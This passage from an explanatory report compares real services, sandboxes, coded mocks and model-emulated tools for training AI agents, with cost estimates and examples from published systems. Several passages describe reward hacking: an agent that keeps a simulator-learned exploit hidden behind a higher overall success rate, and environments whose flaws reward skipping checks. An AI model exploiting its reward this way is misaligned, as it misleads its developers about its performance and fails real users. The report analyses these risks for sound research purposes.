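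Composer's needless questions show that a new fault can appear when training moves to live users. Its reward made asking questions safe, so it asked too many. Agents trained on overly helpful simulated customers may have the opposite fault and ask too few. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether any habit from the simulated stage came first, so the case doesn't show one exploit turning into another.

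No published study described here tracks a specific exploit from a simulator to interactions with real people. Zeng and colleagues' temperature experiment and the leak that Cai and colleagues recorded come closest, but neither involved people. Suh and colleagues tested assistants with people, but measured which assistant participants preferred, not how often a particular habit appeared.

An agent's overall success rate with real users doesn't show whether it still uses an exploit it learned in simulation. Suppose an agent completed 60% of real customers' tasks before training. After training, it uses the exploit in 10% of conversations and always fails in them, but it succeeds in 72% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 72%, or about 65%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would see an improvement and miss the exploit.

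## When should training use real services, mocks or model-emulated tools?

If a task changes stored data, the tool should usually be ordinary code that stores the data and updates it, either a mock service or the real software running in isolation. Model-emulated tools are better suited to lookups across many services, where an invented detail does less harm. Their advantage in setup cost has shrunk because language models can now write a mock for about a dollar or less.

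An agent can train on a live service or a sandboxed one, which is the actual software running on the developer's own machines or in a test account. A sandbox behaves like the live service, harms nobody and is usually easy to reset. Coding agents can train this way because compilers and test suites run almost anywhere. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes more than 10,000 coding sandboxes running at once. An airline is unlikely to provide a copy of its reservation system, so for many business services a developer can expect a test account at most.

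### The price of 928,000 calls

ParaAgent, an agent that Yue and colleagues trained to find and combine tools, gives a realistic scale for a cost estimate. Its reinforcement learning used 16,384 tasks, went through them twice and made eight attempts each time. The example conversations used to prepare the agent contain 3.54 tool calls on average. If the attempts in training were similar, the run needed

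16,384 × 2 × 8 × 3.54 ≈ 928,000 calls

| Tool | Price per call | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Real cloud storage | About $0.0000012 | About $1 |
| Paid web service | $0.005 (an assumed price) | $4,640 |
| Emulator using a language model at list price | $0.01 to $0.68 | $9,280 to $631,000 |
| Local code | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The storage price comes from Mazhar and colleagues' tests of cloud emulators, in which about 60 million calls to a real service cost $74.50. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the emulator prices in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, along with response times of 11 to 49 seconds. *AutoForge* (2025) found that running a mock's function as local code takes virtually no time.

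Small emulators can be much faster than commercial search services. The 1.5-billion-parameter model GTM answered in about 0.5 seconds on one graphics card, while Ren and colleagues list 0.7 to 15 seconds for the search services. Most of those search times come from SerpApi, a vendor whose own service was the fastest on the list. Rate limits can matter more than response times. The search service in Ren and colleagues' experiment accepted 40 requests a minute, so 928,000 calls would take 16 days.

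Faster tools may save little time when training customer-service agents. In *AutoForge*, the slow part of each exchange was waiting for the simulated customer to reply.

### When building a tool costs more than calling it

A mock costs money to build but almost nothing to call. If a mock costs F to build and an emulated response costs c, the mock is cheaper once the tool receives more than F / c calls. Suppose writing a tool and checking it against the real service takes $200 of an engineer's time (an invented figure), and an emulated response costs $0.01. The mock is then cheaper after 20,000 calls. The next table spreads the same 928,000 calls evenly over 20 tools, and then over the 50,011 in ParaAgent's library.

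| | 20 tools | 50,011 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per tool | 46,400 | 19 |
| Emulator, $0.01 a response | $9,280 | $9,280 |
| Mock written and checked by an engineer | $4,000 | $10 million |
| Mock written by a language model | Under $1 | About $810 |

The engineer's mock costs less than half as much as the emulator for 20 tools, but about a thousand times as much for 50,011 tools.

The last row uses figures from *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5 to write 1,000 environments with about 35 tools each, at $57.09 per 100 environments. Generated code is cheaper than emulation at either scale. But because these environments are invented, they can teach an agent how booking systems generally work, not which requests a particular airline's system will reject. Finding that out is a large part of what the $200 pays for. The generated environments also assume that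 the user has already logged in, so the agent gets no practice in checking identity.

Some tools are hard to simulate in code. *ToolVerse* (2026) turned existing lists of tools into code with small databases and discarded about 20% of the lists, mostly because the tools depended on outside services, complex real-time data or side effects that were hard to imitate. An emulator can always produce a response for such a tool, but it has no more access to the missing data than the code did.

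### The three options compared

Entries in italics are judgements. The others rest on published figures or descriptions.

| | Real service | Mock service | Model-emulated tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per call | From about a millionth of a dollar for storage; *often far more elsewhere* | Close to zero | $0.01–$0.68 at list prices; *less with a small model* |
| Speed | 0.7–15 seconds for web search | Negligible | 0.5 seconds for a small model, 11–49 for an elaborate emulator |
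| Repeatability | *Low when live, high in a sandbox* | *High* | *Low, unless responses are stored* |
| Reset | *Often impossible when live, usually easy in a sandbox* | Easy, with separate data for each attempt | *Easy, since little or nothing is stored* |
| Breadth of tools | *Limited by accounts, keys and fees* | 35,062 tools in the 1,000 generated environments | 50,011 tools in ParaAgent's library |
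| Accuracy of state | *Correct by definition* | Consistent, but 37% of functions in two mature cloud emulators could differ from the real ones | All data right in 10–23% of calls that change something |
| Error realism | *Complete, though rare errors seldom occur* | *Only the errors somebody wrote* | *Plausible, but some are invented* |
| Safety | *Harm is possible unless the service is isolated* | *No outside harm* | *No outside harm* |
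| Upkeep | *Repair the connection when the service changes* | *Check against the service again and update the code* | *Update the documentation or retrain* |

The two figures for state accuracy measure different things. Mazhar and colleagues counted a function as faulty if they found any difference from the real service, while Liu and colleagues scored individual calls to coded mocks.

### What developers report doing

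Developers of large models use more than one of these options. For general tool use, the Kimi K2 team collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools and invented over 20,000 others. The real tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to find and call outside tools. When a model called a tool, a simulator returned the result and updated its own state, and it sometimes returned partial failures. The team fine-tuned on the conversations that a language-model judge considered successful. For coding, where *Kimi K2 Technical Report* says authenticity is crucial, the team used real sandboxes.

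The food-delivery company Meituan relied on generated code and databases for reinforcement learning in general tool use. According to *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), more than 95% of the tool designs became working tools, and up to 32,000 environments ran at once on roughly 400 machines. Adding tools to an environment was harder than writing them. Each new tool can require records that must be consistent with those used by other tools. If the records conflict, a correct series of calls can fail and receive a low reward. The team therefore added a tool only when everything it depended on was already in place.

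Meituan also tested the effect of adding ambiguous user requests and unreliable tools to training. The developers increased this noise gradually and kept every task solvable.

| Test | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| τ²-bench with noise | 62.2% | 67.1% |
| VitaBench | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| VitaBench with noise | 13.3% | 20.5% |

The model trained with noise did substantially better on the noisy tests and no worse on the ordinary ones. Because the noise affected both users and tools, the results don't show how much of the gain came from practising with tool failures. The noisy tests probably also resembled the model's training, which would give it an advantage.

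Other developers use real servers where they can. Toucan, a 2025 dataset, contains 1.5 million examples made with real MCP servers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, combines generated environments with public MCP servers. Its developers chose servers that an agent could reach without a private key or a company purchase. They then tried each tool with realistic inputs and kept those that returned real data. They used the resulting conversations in an intermediate stage of training.

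A server that anyone can use without a key is unlikely to hold customers' bookings or payments, and the toolsets that *ToolVerse* discarded often had side effects. Agents may therefore get the least realistic practice with the services where mistakes do the most harm.

Both real services and mocks can use MCP, so you can't tell from the label "MCP" whether a tool is real. The 20 "live" servers in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) are the researchers' own code. They keep separate data for each attempt and can reject an expired coupon or a payment that exceeds the balance, which a fixed set of stored responses can't do reliably. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) trained coding, research and general tool-use agents through MCP and changed only the task specification between them. A shared interface should also make it easier to replace a mock with the real service late in training.

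### Combining rules, stored responses and a model

ParaAgent's training environment has three layers, each of which covers a weakness of the others.

- **Rules** check that the tool exists and that the call has the required arguments in the right form. This catches malformed calls that a language model might let through. The rules also inject rate limits and network failures, at a rate of 5% when the researchers generated example conversations.
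- **A cache** returns a stored response if the same call has been made before. This saves computing and keeps the facts the same across attempts, which GRPO needs for a fair comparison.
- **A 14-billion-parameter model** answers valid calls that the cache doesn't cover. It makes a library of 50,011 tools possible without code for each one.

Yue and colleagues describe the model's 241,949 request-response pairs, selected from 747,226, as real, but 10,000 came from Simia, for which Li and colleagues had language models write the responses. Language models also helped clean and complete the collection. The 66,576 pairs from Toucan give the model some grounding in how real servers respond.

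No layer keeps track of changes. The model's prompt contains the tool's documentation and the current request, but no earlier calls. The cache, like simple replay, still shows an active reservation when a lookup is repeated after a cancellation. An agent that checked its work would have reason to cancel again, while one that didn't check would finish sooner. The rules check the form of a call, not whether the ticket is refundable.

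After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning in this environment raised the agent's success from 31.9% to 49.7% on ToolBench, a test of finding and calling web services, and from 20% to 24% on API-Bank. The second gain is only two more tasks out of 50. The experiments compared rewards and training stages but kept the environment the same, so they don't show what each of its layers contributed.

Long and colleagues add the missing state in a system called Trace2Env. A language model first compiles a reference book of action formats, examples and rules from recordings of a real environment. During an episode, another model uses the book to propose a response and a list of changes to the stored state. A program tests the changes on a copy of the state and saves them only if they satisfy the rules. If an agent deletes report.txt, a later attempt to read the file should return an error, even if the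 deletion itself produced no message.

In tests on text-based games, actions that an agent chose inside Trace2Env were valid in the real game more often than actions chosen with an ordinary prompted emulator. But a model infers Trace2Env's state from recordings, so it may miss rules that never appeared in them. When only a few functions change data, it is simpler to write those in code and use a model for the rest. An airline mock could keep reservations and refunds in a database and use a model to answer questions about airport facilities.

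### Four questions for choosing

1. **Does the task change stored data?** If it does, use a mock or a sandboxed real service. If it only reads data, a live service or an emulator may be enough.
2. **Can a program compute the reward from that data?** If so, the records have to be exact, which is another reason to use code. If not, a language model can judge the conversation, as in Simia. Wang and colleagues take a middle course and show a language-model judge what changed in the database. The judge can also report that the environment itself failed, so that a broken tool doesn't have to count as the agent's mistake.
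3. **How harmful is a mistake?** If it could cost somebody money or destroy data, keep the live service out of training and use an isolated copy or a test account.
4. **How many tools are needed?** For a few, it is worth writing the code carefully and checking it against the real service. For hundreds, generate the code, and save emulators for tools that nobody can code well.

When these considerations conflict, tracking state accurately and avoiding harm should count for more than offering a wide range of tools. For example, an agent trained with 5,000 unreliable refund tools may be worse prepared than one trained with a single accurate tool.

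**Flight cancellation** changes data, and a wrong cancellation can make a customer miss the trip. A program can check most of the result, but not whether the agent explained the refund properly. The task needs perhaps a dozen functions, so a coded mock is the clear choice. The mock should enforce the same rules as the airline's system, require the agent to verify the customer's identity, and sometimes time out. If the airline has a test system, differential testing against it can find calls that the mock wrongly accepts.

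**Web research** usually only reads information and needs just two or three tools. The reward comes from comparing the agent's answer with a known one. Mistakes do little harm as long as the agent can't post messages or submit forms. Real search is the best default if the budget and rate limit allow it, and the results can be stored so that every attempt at a question uses the same pages. Early in training, an emulator that has the correct answers is a reasonable substitute.

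**Cloud administration** is the hardest of the three. The agent creates and deletes resources, a program can inspect the outcome, a mistake can erase a company's data, and there may be hundreds of functions. Real storage calls are cheap enough for a developer to train the agent in test accounts that contain nothing valuable, have a spending limit and can't reach other systems. Starting servers costs more and takes longer, and every attempt needs its own resources and a thorough clean-up. A coded emulator can handle most of the training on servers. The developer should still check the emulator regularly by repeating a sample of the agent's calls in a real test account, starting with those that delete data or change permissions.
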